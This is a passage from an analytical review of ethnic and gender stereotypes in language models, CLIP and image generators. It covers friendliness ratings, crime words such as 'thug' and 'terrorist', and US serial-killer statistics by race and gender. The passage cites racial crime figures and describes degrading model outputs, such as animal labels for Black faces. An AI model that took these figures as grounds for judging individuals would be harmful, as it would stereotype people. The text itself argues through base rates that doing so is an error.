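In all ten models, white people scored lowest of the five ethnic groups, and men scored lower than women. These are the most consistent results, and they do not depend on the control. The models' scores match the surveys for women and older people, but they reverse the usual stereotype about white and Black people. Fagan and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have caused this reversal by responding to earlier studies that found negative bias, but their experiment cannot test the idea.

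Fagan and colleagues also use the scores to infer each model's default person. If that default is a white man, adding "white" or "man" provides no new information, so the score should stay about the same. Six of the ten models showed no significant difference between a white person and the control, and seven showed none between a man and the control. Most showed none for middle-aged people either. They conclude that the default is a white man who is middle-aged or a young adult.

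However, equal scores do not prove that the model imagined that group. A model with no default ethnicity for "a person" would also score "white" and "a person" equally if it added points whenever a prompt named a minority.

In both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Native Americans scored closest to the control of all the ethnic groups, and white people scored furthest from it. Naming a race may in itself have lowered the score, since GPT-4 Turbo gave every group except Pacific Islanders a lower score than "a person". That seems more likely than the two models picturing a Native American by default. Fagan and colleagues do not know why these two models behave differently, and GPT-4o Mini, from the same company, follows the usual pattern. Placebo prompts, which add an irrelevant detail, would have helped to test whether naming a race lowers the score.

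The inference about gender has a similar weakness. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored men 2.5 points below the control and women only 0.5 above it, so its score for a "person" was closer to its score for women. The same is true of DeepSeek R1, while the other eight models scored a "person" closer to men. On their own, these scores are weak evidence for a white and male default. The white default is more believable because image generators and written characters also suggest it, while the evidence for a male default is mixed both here and elsewhere.

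Small changes in wording also affected the scores. The standard deviation between the four wordings of a scenario was usually 4 to 8 points, larger than most of the differences between groups. This matters less when comparing group averages, because every group appeared in the same scenarios and wordings. If each score varies by about 6 points, the average of 412 scores should vary by only about 0.3 (6 divided by the square root of 412). When Fagan and colleagues ran the experiment twice on two of the models, no average changed by more than half a point. A 5-point gap between two groups' averages is therefore probably real, but the same gap between two individual answers could easily come from the wording.

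### Newer tests of favourable treatment

Later studies of moral judgment also find that models tend to favour women. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They wrote four versions of each post, pairing a male or female writer with a male or female other party. Four models, including GPT-5 mini, then judged whether the writer was at fault. Changing someone's gender changed 5% to 19% of the verdicts, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured the woman.

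The other party's gender affected the models' judgments more than the writer's did. Making the writer a woman reduced the writer's odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model, while making the other party a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one example, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of the cost. Three of the four models excused him when his partner was a man but blamed him when his partner was a woman.

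The models may therefore treat women more as people who need protection than as people who behave better. Sharma and colleagues connect this with benevolent sexism, an attitude that idealises women and treats them as dependent. The overall effect is smaller than the odds suggest. The net shift towards women, after subtracting the changes that favoured men, was 1.7% to 5.2% of all comparisons.

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found that several models put men at a disadvantage in moral judgments. People showed a similar bias in experiments the paper cites, where they were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. The models may have picked up this bias from human writing, but the paper's data cannot confirm it.

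The high score for non-binary people also has a parallel in newer work. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) made 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, changing only the gender and pronouns, and had models from six families label each version fair or unfair. In the best-performing model, sentences about one non-binary person were up to 19.6% more likely to be labeled "fair".

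In all these experiments, models judge a short text in which the group is easy to notice. They can behave differently when they write about someone at length. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists read small open models' summaries of people's life stories and found more racial stereotypes in those about Black people and more gender stereotypes in those about men. The result for men agrees with the other studies, but the result for Black people is the opposite of what the helpfulness ratings suggest. So it is too early to say that language models have become biased in favour of Black people in general.

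### Which words come up

Two groups can get the same warmth rating even though warmth comes up much more often in descriptions of one of them. Nicolas and Caliskan call the rating "direction" and the frequency "representativeness". For example, Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but in free descriptions they mostly use warmth words for nurses and competence words for doctors.

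Nicolas and Caliskan had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, list the characteristics that society associates with various groups. Warmth words made up more of the list for women than for men. The difference in how positive those words were narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the model may well have described women as warmer too. The two measures diverge more clearly for Christians and Hindus, who had almost identical warmth ratings even though warmth was a much larger part of the description of Christians.

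Models can also associate particular words with combinations of ethnicity and gender. *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) combined 400 first names from 40 groups (20 ethnicities and two genders) with 730 descriptions and three templates to make 876,000 sentences. It measured each sentence's perplexity, which is low when a model assigns the words a high probability, and adjusted for some names being more common than others. Llama 3 8B associated "shy" and "cute" with Japanese women's names, "quiet" and "good at math" with Chinese women's names, and "macho" with Hispanic men's names.

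Siddique and colleagues argue that words such as "cute" and "quiet" reflect an old stereotype of Asian women as submissive. The words sound harmless, and some people would take them as compliments, so a test that only counted positive and negative words would probably miss the stereotype.

The team found a significant link to at least one group for 147 of the 730 descriptions (20%). This is weak evidence, because with 40 groups and a threshold of 1%, chance alone would produce at least one link for about a third of the descriptions (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33), assuming that the groups' scores are independent and roughly normally distributed. A separate check of 44 stereotypes that people had reported in an earlier survey gives stronger evidence. Using Llama 3's scores to choose among four ethnic groups gave the right answer half the time, twice as often as guessing would.

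### Who appears in pictures of friendly people

Image generators have to produce a specific face, so they cannot rate everyone as friendly. *Unveiling Bias* (Cordero, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to make 100 images for each of 28 prompts about jobs, activities and character traits. One researcher labelled the race and gender of every person. For "Show me a friendly person", 55.6% of the people were white, 17.2% Asian, 6.1% Middle Eastern, 5.1% Black and 5.1% Latino, and the researcher could not identify the race of most of the rest. Women made up 52.5%.

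The experiment did not include a prompt for just "a person", so it is hard to know how much the word "friendly" changed the images. The closest substitute is the full set of 2,800 images, in which 47% of the people were white, 7% were Black and about 52% were women. With 100 images per prompt, the sampling error is up to ten percentage points either way. The results for "friendly" are all within ten points of those for the full set, so the word may have had little effect on the race or gender of the people shown.

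"Affectionate", by contrast, produced 72.2% women, about 20 points more than the full set, while its share of white people (49.0%) was close to normal. "Dedicated" produced 59.6% women and "organized" 46.9%. DALL-E 3 therefore seems to link women with tenderness more than with good qualities in general. The dishonest traits in the study, such as "corrupt", produced mostly white men.

Other generators show a similar difference between words. *Draw an Ugly Person* (2025) included prompts with antonyms of "ugly" that describe looks or character. "Kind", "sweet" and "gentle" produced more women than men, but "selfless" was almost even. White people were the majority for half of the antonyms, including "gentle" and "honest", and nearly everyone was a young adult.

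*A Friendly Face* had already found mixed results with three older generators, making 12 pictures per adjective with each in October 2022. Midjourney drew more women for "friendly" and "likable", but DALL-E 2's gender balance did not differ significantly between warm and cold words. All three systems drew younger people for "likable", although people in the surveys saw older people as warmer. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion also drew lighter skin for cold words than for warm ones, which again contradicts the stereotype about Black people. With so few pictures, the smaller differences are weak evidence.

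A model can rate a group as helpful and still rarely draw its members as friendly people. DALL-E 3 drew about eleven friendly white people for every friendly Black person. But the three OpenAI language models that Fagan and colleagues tested all rated a Black person as more likely to help than a white person, by 1.8 points in GPT-4 Turbo, 1.9 in GPT-4o and 4.5 in GPT-4o Mini. Because these are different systems from DALL-E 3, the comparison does not prove that one model does both. Still, by Bayes' theorem, we would expect this pattern if a generator draws few Black people for any prompt.

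The shortage is most severe for some combinations of traits. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* made 56,000 faces with eight generators, using a plain prompt and prompts for six emotions. Young Black women averaged 1.3% of the faces, about a quarter of what an unbiased generator would produce. Prompts for negative emotions such as sadness and fear produced more white, middle-aged men. So white men can be common in pictures of unhappy people and get the lowest ratings for kindness, while young Black women hardly appear in the pictures.

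## Criminals, terrorists and serial killers

AI models picture wrongdoers in different ways. Several versions of Stable Diffusion draw a "thug" as a Black man and a "terrorist" as a Middle Eastern man, while DALL-E 3 draws a "corrupt" person as a white man. The most consistent result is that image generators draw wrongdoers as men, but this pattern does not hold in the stories that language models write about murderers. The models tested below on words for crime and wrongdoing all came out in 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

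### Crime words in CLIP

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release of its language model GPT-2, describes a strong association between the word "criminal" and men in the model's outputs. OpenAI called these findings preliminary. Its tests for gender, race and religion bias found no significant difference between the largest version of GPT-2 and one about half the size.

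Two years later, in *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP choose the best of 21 labels for each of 10,000 face photographs from FairFace. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, four were "animal" and the names of three apes, and three were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP chose a crime label for 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. By race, the share was 24.9% for white faces, 24.4% for Indian, 19.7% for Middle Eastern, 16.4% for Black, 10.8% for Latino, 4.4% for Southeast Asian and 1.3% for East Asian faces.

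White faces may have received the most crime labels because of which labels were available. CLIP had to pick one label per face, so it could choose "criminal" just because the alternatives fitted badly. In Wolfe and Caliskan's ranking test, CLIP often ranked labels without a race above labels with one when the face was white. In this experiment, the only labels that didn't name a race were the crime and animal labels.

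CLIP also gave an animal label to 14.4% of Black faces, nearly twice the share for any other group. This error is degrading, and it also lowers the crime figure for Black faces, because a face labelled "gorilla" cannot also be labelled "thief". Among faces without animal labels, CLIP labelled about 19% of Black faces and 26% of white faces as criminals, so excluding the animal labels narrows the gap only slightly.

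Young people had received many of the crime and animal labels. When Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to the list, the share of 10-to-19-year-olds given a crime or animal label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Whether a model assigns a crime label in this kind of test therefore depends on which other labels are available.

The team also had CLIP choose occupations for photographs of members of the US Congress. The most likely labels for both men and women were sensible, such as "lawmaker". But when the team accepted labels with a probability as low as 0.5%, "prisoner" and "mobster" appeared for men, and "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women. A model can therefore contain an association that is too weak to change its top answer.

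In an audit called So-B-IT, Hamidieh and colleagues ran a retrieval test on 374 words. The test finds the 100 faces in the balanced FairFace set that best match a phrase, so labels do not compete with each other. For "terrorist", most of the faces were Middle Eastern men.

Hamidieh and colleagues probably go a bit too far when they argue that only the model's own bias can explain such a result, since the pictures show little besides a face. Hausladen and colleagues found that smiles, lighting and pose also affect CLIP's scores. Photographs of different groups may differ in these respects, or in how many of the men have beards.

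The audit also measured, in standard deviations, how much better each word fits one group's faces than everyone else's. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on public web images, the highest-scoring crime word was "terrorist" for Middle Eastern faces (1.05), "felon" for Black faces (0.37), "psychopath" for white faces (0.32), "gang-related" for Latino faces (0.20) and "fraud" for Indian faces. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random Middle Eastern face would fit "terrorist" better than a random face from another group nearly 80% of the time. For white faces and "psychopath", the figure would be only about 59%, where 50% would mean no link. The audit lists the top word for each group, not the top group for each word, so another group might fit "psychopath" even better than white faces do.

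For gender, the top crime word for men was again "terrorist" (0.75). No crime word on the list leaned noticeably towards women, and the top one for women, "abnormal", scored only 0.02.

### "Thug" and "terrorist" in Stable Diffusion

Later versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP to interpret the user's text, so CLIP's associations could carry over into the pictures. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten descriptions, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of a thug". They describe dark-skinned faces with stereotypically Black features for "a thug" and "a person stealing", and brown faces with dark hair and beards for "a terrorist". "An illegal person" also produced brown faces, which they connect with American ideas about Latin American immigrants.

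For these words, Bianchi and colleagues relied more on examples and description than on counts. They also object to some of the requests themselves. A face can't show that someone is poor or a thief, so a generator asked to draw "the face of a poor person" or of a thief has to assume what such people look like.

*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) tested these descriptions on three versions of Stable Diffusion, with 50 images per description from each version. The table gives the most common group in each case.

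| Description | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | Version XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thug" | Black, 98.0% | Black, 79.5% | Black, 86.0% |
| "terrorist" | Middle Eastern, 82.0% | Middle Eastern, 66.7% | Middle Eastern, 66.7% |
| "person stealing" | Black, 70.5% | Black, 38.7% | Black, 42.5% |
| "illegal person" | Latino, 89.6% | Black, 62.8% | Asian, 67.3% |

In all three versions, every "terrorist" and nearly every "thug" was a man. The share of men for "person stealing" rose from 67.4% in version 1.5 to 91.9% in version XL.

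The race labels are less certain than the gender labels. Two automatic classifiers agreed on race in only 56% of the images in the study, and people helped settle the rest. A sample of 50 images also has a sampling error of up to 14 percentage points either way. The fall for "terrorist" could therefore be due to chance, but the results for "thug" are too lopsided for these errors to explain.

The link between "thug" and Black men is also much stronger than the percentages alone suggest, because this generator does not normally draw many Black people. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, about 10% of the workers drawn by four versions of Stable Diffusion were Black, and most were white. The word "thug" must therefore override the model's tendency to draw white people. A result of 98% white would be much weaker evidence of an association, because the model draws mostly white people anyway.

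For "illegal person", by contrast, a different group appeared most often in each version. White people almost never appeared for any of the negative descriptions, and the updates seem to have moved some stereotypes from one minority to another. The study suggests that version XL's training data contained many stereotyped pictures of Asian people, but the developer has not disclosed that data.

Other crime words also produce dark-skinned men in version XL. For *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) generated a large set of portraits for each of 40 prompts, then lined up the faces and took the median colour of every pixel to make one composite per prompt. The composites for "convict", "drug dealer", "felon", "gang member", "inmate" and "prisoner" were all men with a skin tone of 8 or 9 on the ten-point Monk scale. The composites for most white-collar workers had a skin tone of 5 or 6.

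However, groups not defined by crime had dark skin too. Immigrants, refugees, homeless people, street vendors and activists also came out at 8, and deportees at 9. The model may therefore link dark skin with poverty and exclusion at least as much as with breaking the law. The gender result is not very informative either, since 34 of the 40 composites were men. Six composites picked at random would all be men about 35% of the time.

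A composite also hides variety. If 60% of the "felons" had dark skin and 40% had pale skin, the median would still look dark. The method is therefore good for finding the direction of a skew but not for measuring its size. Ding and colleagues also found that software rated darker composites as angrier, but the software could itself be biased in how it rates dark faces.

Newer open image generators may produce less extreme stereotypes. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025) compared a model based on Stable Diffusion XL with two systems from 2024, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. For "thug", the older model drew four Black faces that resembled police file photos, while the newer two were less skewed. For "terrorist", the newer two drew a person in a mask that hid any sign of ethnicity, although this doesn't prove that they no longer associate terrorists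 with a particular ethnicity. Peinl made only four images per prompt with each model, so these results are weak evidence.

The tendency to draw men extends to bad behaviour in general. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), which tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, reports that men appeared in 87% of images of negative actions and 47% of images of positive ones.

### White criminals in DALL-E 3

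In the image study by Cordero and colleagues that included the prompt for "a friendly person", DALL-E 3 also drew wrongdoers as men, but most of them were white.

| Word in the prompt | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|
| "criminal" | 93.9% | 68.4% |
| "dishonest" | 92.6% | 73.9% |
| "unethical" | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| "corrupt" | 100% | 93.3% |
| All 28 prompts | 48% | 47% |

White men must account for at least 62% of the "criminals" and 93% of the "corrupt" people. Of the "criminals", 14.3% were Asian, 5.1% were Black, 5.1% were Latino and 7.1% were of a race the researcher could not identify.

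Cordero and colleagues wonder whether OpenAI programmed the system to avoid common stereotypes, such as that of the Black criminal. The low share of Black people is weak evidence either way, because it was only 7% across all the prompts. For "criminal", the shares that fell most were those of Middle Eastern people, from 11% to none, and Asian people, from 22% to 14%. Deliberate avoidance could explain the absence of Middle Eastern criminals, but so could many other things.

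When DALL-E 3 was prompted for "a person in a corporate meeting", only 24.2% of the people it drew were men and 38.9% were white, so a link between "corrupt" and business does not explain why it drew corrupt people as white men. These men may have been stock characters, since the examples in the study include a mobster and, for dishonesty, a Pinocchio figure.

Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 may appear to have opposite stereotypes partly because the studies used different words. "Thug" has a much stronger racial history in the US than "criminal" does. A proper comparison would require giving both systems the same list of words.

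### Murderers in stories

Language models portray criminals differently again, at least when a prompt draws attention to fairness. In *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024) had four models write 500-word stories about a person who had committed murder, robbery, fraud, vandalism, a drug offence or drunk driving. Each model wrote 100 stories per crime, for a total of 2,400 across the four models. The same models then labelled each offender's gender, age and race.

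The prompt names no group, but its unusual wording might well lead a model to avoid the most obvious stereotypes. The user states that race, ethnicity, age and gender "should not play a role", then asks for them anyway "so that my government can help them".

Men made up a much smaller share of the models' murderers than of the murderers in FBI data, 88% of whom are men. In Gemini 1.5 Pro's stories, 53% were men. Mirza and colleagues report the other models' results as differences from the FBI figure: over 35 percentage points for GPT-4o, at least 55 for Claude 3 Opus and at least 60 for Llama 3 70B. These differences must be shortfalls, because adding even 35 points to 88% would exceed 100%. Men therefore made up less than 53% of GPT-4o's murderers, at most 33% of Claude's and at most 28% of Llama's.

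Gemini still seems to associate murder with men quite strongly. For crimes other than murder, about 96% of its offenders were women, and the word "murder" raised the share of men by roughly 50 points.

GPT-4o, Claude and Llama wrote about many white offenders, while Gemini wrote about far fewer. These race results are harder to trust than the gender results because the labels covered only Black, white and Asian people. The labelling prompt also gave "Hispanic" and "White" as its example answer, which may have made the models more likely to choose "white". The example was also a man, so it cannot explain why there were so many women.

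### One scene with four different people

Models that answer questions about pictures can seem unbiased in one test and biased in another. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used the image generator Midjourney to make sets of four nearly identical pictures, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in the same situation. Ten of the 50 situations could be innocent or criminal. For example, a person in a ski mask may be a skier or a robber.

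They first asked four open models to choose between the innocent and the criminal explanation, three times per picture. No model's answers differed significantly between Black and white people. But each model gave only 60 answers per race, so the test could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

Differences appeared when Fraser and Kiritchenko asked for descriptions and stories instead. They picked out the words that a model used more often for one of the four people than for the others. When the person wore an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models connected the Black man with crime or prison, three did so for the white man, two for the Black woman and none for the white woman. One model wrote in the white woman's voice that the orange suit made her feel professional.

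The results differed by gender as well as race. Four models each described two pictures of men, and they described the man as a criminal in seven of eight cases. They did so in two of eight cases for women, six of eight for Black people and three of eight for white people.

Three of the ten situations showed a clear bias against Black men or Black women. In a courtroom, for instance, some of the models connected the Black man or the Black woman with crime, but none connected either white person with it. In pictures of Black people with a baseball bat or a ski mask, mPLUG-Owl described guns that were not there. But for the ski mask, another model, miniGPT-4, described only the white man as a criminal. With so many combinations of pictures and models, a few differences in either direction could be due to chance. The jumpsuit result is more convincing because the four models gave such similar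 results.

### What a "serial killer" might look like

Nobody appears to have published an audit of the ethnicity and gender that models give "a serial killer" in text or images. Individual pictures posted online cannot fill this gap, partly because people are more likely to share results that surprise or annoy them.

The results for other words make it likely that an image generator would usually draw a man. I am less confident about text, because the murder stories had many women. Also, when Amidei and colleagues raised their imaginary people's scores for aggression and antisocial behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B's characters were more often male, while GPT-4o's became mostly non-binary.

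The evidence about ethnicity is weaker. Some results suggest that models would picture a serial killer as white. OpenCLIP slightly associates white faces with "psychopath", DALL-E 3's criminals were mostly white, and three language models wrote about many white offenders. But Stable Diffusion XL's felons and convicts had dark skin. The words also mean different things. "Murder" includes killings during robberies and family quarrels, "criminal" includes shoplifters, and "corrupt" suggests someone who holds office. None of these results can give a percentage for serial killers or show that most models would picture one as white.

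If models do picture a serial killer as a white man, the reason may be that people associate each crime word with a different group. People often use "serial killer" in true crime and films, and some of the most famous American examples, such as Ted Bundy and Jeffrey Dahmer, were white men. Bianchi and colleagues connect the pictures of terrorists with an American narrative about brown men with beards, and the pictures of thieves with media images of Black men. A model that learned each word from such material would picture different people for each. If this explanation is right, white men should appear beside "serial killer" in the training data more often than beside "thug" or "terrorist".

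A simpler possibility is that the model draws its default person. Balestri's classifier labelled 96.9% of GPT Image 1.5's faces as white when the prompts didn't mention crime. If 97% of its serial killers were white too, the phrase "serial killer" would have no measurable link with ethnicity, and a study that didn't also test the prompt "a person" could easily mistake the default for a stereotype of serial killers.

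Developers may also have discouraged their models from drawing minorities as criminals, leaving mostly white people in those images. If so, the share of white people should rise after post-training, and it should rise more for "thug" than for "serial killer" if the model already drew serial killers as mostly white. Comparing several hundred outputs each for "a person", "a murderer", "a thug" and "a serial killer" from the same model before and after post-training would do much to distinguish these explanations.

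## Biased compared with what

Even a reliable percentage can show that a model is biased only when it is compared with a baseline. Of the people in the 2,800 images that Cordero and colleagues made with DALL-E 3, 47% were white. That could be too few or too many, depending on the baseline.

Researchers mostly use one of four baselines. The simplest is equal shares, where every group appears equally often. The second is the population of a country or of the world. For a category such as "a nurse", the third is the people who actually belong to it, if someone has counted them. The fourth is the training data, meaning the images and texts the model learned from.

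| Baseline for the whole set of images | White share | How 47% compares |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of five groups | 20% | High |
| US population | 60–72% | Low |
| World population | about 15% | High |
| DALL-E 3's training images | undisclosed | Unknown |

The prompts named no country, so neither the US nor the world is clearly the right comparison. The world figure comes from a website of doubtful quality and depends on who counts as white, but 47% would still be high even if the true share were 30%. A comparison with equal shares depends on how many groups are used. Each group's share would be 14% with FairFace's seven groups, instead of 20% with five.

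The images come from 28 prompts, so it only makes sense to compare them with real people in a category one prompt at a time. White people made up 27% of the doctors in DALL-E 3's images, which is lower than their share of US physicians (about 56%) but higher than their share of the world's population.

Finding the right comparison group can be difficult. For "musician", Cordero and colleagues used members of American orchestras, who are 79% white and poorly represent musicians such as rappers and wedding bands. For "criminal", they took gender figures from federal prisons and race figures from arrests, which cover different groups of people. Some of the comparison figures also look wrong. They imply that 96% of people who meditate are men, which the paper attributes to a source missing from its reference list.

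The paper also prints the same race and gender figures for "maid" and "mechanic", including 36.5% white, 30.2% Asian and 88.9% women. Two separate sets of 100 images are unlikely to match on every figure, so this is probably a copying error. That makes both rows unreliable, along with the paper's remark that DALL-E 3 draws most mechanics as women. One wrong prompt out of 28 could change the overall 47% by at most 2.3 percentage points.

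### Who the recorded serial killers are

Serial killers are a good test case because people have a clear image of them and researchers have tried to count them. There is no official arrest data for serial killers (Call, *Serial Entertainment*). The largest public counts come from a database run by Radford University and Florida Gulf Coast University, which includes anyone who unlawfully killed at least two people in separate events. *Serial Killer Statistics* (Aamodt, 2016) summarises the database's records of 4,743 killers, 3,204 of them in the US.

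| Decade | US killers | White | Black | Hispanic | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 217 | 68.9% | 28.3% | 1.4% | 90.8% |
| 1970s | 605 | 60.9% | 33.6% | 4.2% | 94.5% |
| 1980s | 768 | 53.0% | 36.8% | 7.8% | 93.6% |
| 1990s | 669 | 41.4% | 47.1% | 9.0% | 94.6% |
| 2000s | 371 | 32.3% | 54.4% | 11.6% | 91.4% |
| 2010 to September 2016 | 117 | 30.8% | 59.8% | 8.5% | 94.0% |
| All decades, including before 1900 | 3,204 | 51.7% | 39.8% | 6.7% | 90.8% |

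White people were the majority of US serial killers in every decade from the 1900s to the 1980s, but Black killers have outnumbered white ones since the 1990s. White men make up 45.1% of all the US killers and 32.8% of those since 1990. It was therefore reasonable in 1975 to guess that a US serial killer was a white man, but that guess would probably be wrong now.

The evidence on gender is more stable. In *Homicide and Criminal Careers*, Campedelli and D'Orsogna used a later version of the database and found that 94% of 2,888 US killers active between 1940 and 2022 were men. This may be slightly too high, because they dropped records containing the word "poison", and women who kill repeatedly tend to use poison. According to A&E's *Serial Killers* (2023), the psychologist Marissa Harrison puts the share of women at one in six, which would still leave 83% men.

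Researchers disagree more about race. A 2008 FBI report on serial murder, based on a symposium of 135 experts, lists "Serial killers are all white males" among common myths. It adds that the racial mix of serial killers "generally mirrors" that of the US population, and names five killers who were not white. Those five examples disprove "all", but they can't show that the proportions match. Black people's share of the serial killers in the database is about three times their share of the population.

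Walsh (2005), in *African-Americans and Serial Killing in the Media*, also found that Black people were overrepresented among serial killers, but by a smaller margin. Of 413 Black and white killers between 1945 and mid-2004, 90 were Black (22%), about twice the Black share of the population over that period. In Aamodt's figures for the 1950s to the 1990s, about 41% of Black and white killers were Black. One likely reason for the gap is that Walsh relied mainly on published encyclopedias of serial killers. If these books favour famous cases, the count already contains some of the coverage bias it is meant to help measure.

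The database covers only killers whom the police identified, and its recent years are incomplete because investigators may not link murders until long afterwards. It also can't provide a world baseline, since 68% of its killers are from the US, which has about 4% of the world's people. Aamodt warns that its national counts depend on how many killers get caught and reported.

The database's definition of a serial killer may also differ from that of the people who write captions and stories. Among the US killers with a known motive, 32% killed for enjoyment, 30% for money and 6% for a gang or other criminal enterprise. Someone who shot two shopkeepers in separate robberies would count, but few people would picture that person when they typed "a serial killer". Aamodt does not break down the motives by race, so the racial mix could be different among the killers people usually mean.

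### Coverage and the familiar image

On television and in films, serial killers are "usually white males", according to the announcement of the FBI's *Serial Murder* (2008). Part of this image may be out of date. *Serial Murder* traces renewed public interest to cases from the 1970s and 1980s, such as Ted Bundy's, and to 1990s films such as *The Silence of the Lambs*. In the database, an average of 145 US killers were active each year in the 1980s, compared with 54 in 2010–2015. The image therefore took shape when there were more serial killers and most of them were white.

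Uneven media coverage probably helped sustain the stereotype that serial killers are white. Branson (2011), in *The Anonymity of African American Serial Killers*, argues that popular culture made white killers into icons and left Black killers almost invisible. More people have heard of Ted Bundy than could name Lonnie Franklin or Chester Turner, whom *Is serial killing a ‘black and white’ issue?* lists among the most prolific killers in their states.

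Walsh suggests that journalists avoid covering Black serial killers because they fear accusations of racism. But a general fear of such accusations should also have reduced coverage of Black men in connection with other crimes, and the news shows them often. Hessler examined about 160 episodes of four popular true crime podcasts and found that they overrepresented white male criminals, in contrast to mainstream media's focus on Black men.

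Walsh's other suggestion, that Black killers got less attention when their victims were also Black, seems more plausible. In *How True Are True Crime Podcasts*, Wyant and Steinberg (2023) compared more than 250 of the most downloaded podcasts with national crime figures and found that white women were over-represented among the murder victims. If murders of white women attract the most attention, and killers often choose victims of their own race, white killers will become better known even if no editor considers the killer's race.

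Coverage can differ in tone as well as amount. *Black, White, and Read all Over* (Wright and Watts, 2022) analysed 524 newspaper articles about serial rapists. The newspapers dehumanised offenders of every race, but more often described white offenders' behaviour in softer terms that invited sympathy. The crime is different, so this is only indirect evidence about serial killers. A model trained on such articles could learn to describe offenders differently by race even if it showed each race in the right proportion.

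The familiar image of serial killers as white men has misled investigators too. In 2002, two snipers shot 13 people around Washington, DC, killing ten. Mohammed (2024), in *Emerging Tropes*, cites Branson's account that FBI profilers expected white men, which misdirected the search. Both killers were Black, and *African Americans and Serial Killing in the Media* describes the media's shock when this came out. The case shows that the stereotype can do harm even though it is unflattering to the majority group, but one case cannot show how often profilers make this mistake.

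Most serial killers are men in the coverage, the familiar image and the database, but the three differ on whether most are white. Suppose a generator drew serial killers as white in 60% of its images. That would be three times the 20% expected if five groups were shown equally, and close to the white share of the US population. It would match the white share of serial killers in the 1970s and be about twice the share in the 2010s.

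### Almost no man is a serial killer

A model can be right that most serial killers are men and still be badly wrong if it treats men as likely killers. Bayes' theorem shows how large the difference is:

P(killer | man) = P(man | killer) × P(killer) / P(man)

Scientific American's *5 Myths about Serial Killers and Why They Persist* reports an FBI estimate that 25 to 50 serial killers are active in the US at any time. Call cites a higher estimate of 35 to 100 in any given year. Take 100, and assume that the US has 260 million adults, half of them men. P(killer) is then 100 / 260,000,000, or about 0.00000038. With Aamodt's figure of 91% for men, the calculation is:

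P(killer | man) = 0.91 × 0.00000038 / 0.5 ≈ 0.0000007

About one man in 1.4 million is a serial killer, compared with about one woman in 14 million. A man is therefore about ten times as likely as a woman to be a serial killer, but any particular man is still almost certainly not one. If police had missed so many killers that the true number was ten times higher, the rate for men would be about one in 140,000.

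The same is true of race. If 60 of the 100 killers were Black, as the database's latest figures suggest, about one in 600,000 of the roughly 35 million Black adults in the US would be a serial killer.

Even an accurate test would not make such predictions useful. If software recognised every serial killer from a photograph and wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent people, applying it to all American men would flag 91 killers and 1.3 million innocent men. A flagged man would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being a killer. No real system comes close to this accuracy, and a face is poor evidence that someone is a murderer.

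### Why stereotypes exaggerate

People often judge a group by the traits that set it apart instead of the traits that most of its members have. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this representativeness: a trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group. (Nicolas and Caliskan use the same word for how often a topic comes up in descriptions.) Pedro Bordalo and colleagues turned the idea into a formula in *Stereotypes* (2016):

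representativeness of a trait for a group = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

Their best-known example is red hair. About 10% of Irish people have it, compared with about 1% of people worldwide, so its representativeness is about 10. For all other hair colours together, the ratio is 90% / 99%, or about 0.9. Red hair therefore comes to mind first when people think of the Irish, although about 90% of Irish people don't have it.

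In Bordalo and colleagues' model, people overestimate how common a group's most representative traits are. A stereotype can therefore get the direction of a difference between groups right but greatly exaggerate its size. They found this pattern in American politics, where people overestimated how far apart the average liberal and the average conservative were on the issues.

Being male is both common among serial killers and representative of them. Men make up about 91% of serial killers and half of all adults, a ratio of about 1.8. Race is harder to explain this way. In Walsh's data, the Black share of serial killers is about twice the Black share of the general population, so the theory seems to predict that people would picture a serial killer as Black.

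The prediction changes if people compare serial killers with other murderers. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of the serial killers someone has heard of are white, but 40% of the other murderers are. The ratio for being white would then be 2. Mohammed's review describes a similar contrast, with Black men prominent in reports of other violent crimes but mostly absent from reports of serial murder. This explanation is plausible, but a test would have to measure which cases people know about and which group they compare serial killers with.

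CLIP's ideal score depends on a similar ratio. Reading a high score as a frequency is therefore the same mistake as expecting most Irish people to have red hair.

### "The model only reflects reality"

A common defence of skewed outputs is that the model only reflects reality. Cordero and colleagues grant some of its force when they write that it may be arguable to call an AI biased for this. The defence depends on four premises:

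1. The category has a true distribution of ethnicity and gender.
2. The training data record that distribution.
3. The model reproduces what the data record.
4. It is acceptable for the model to reproduce it.

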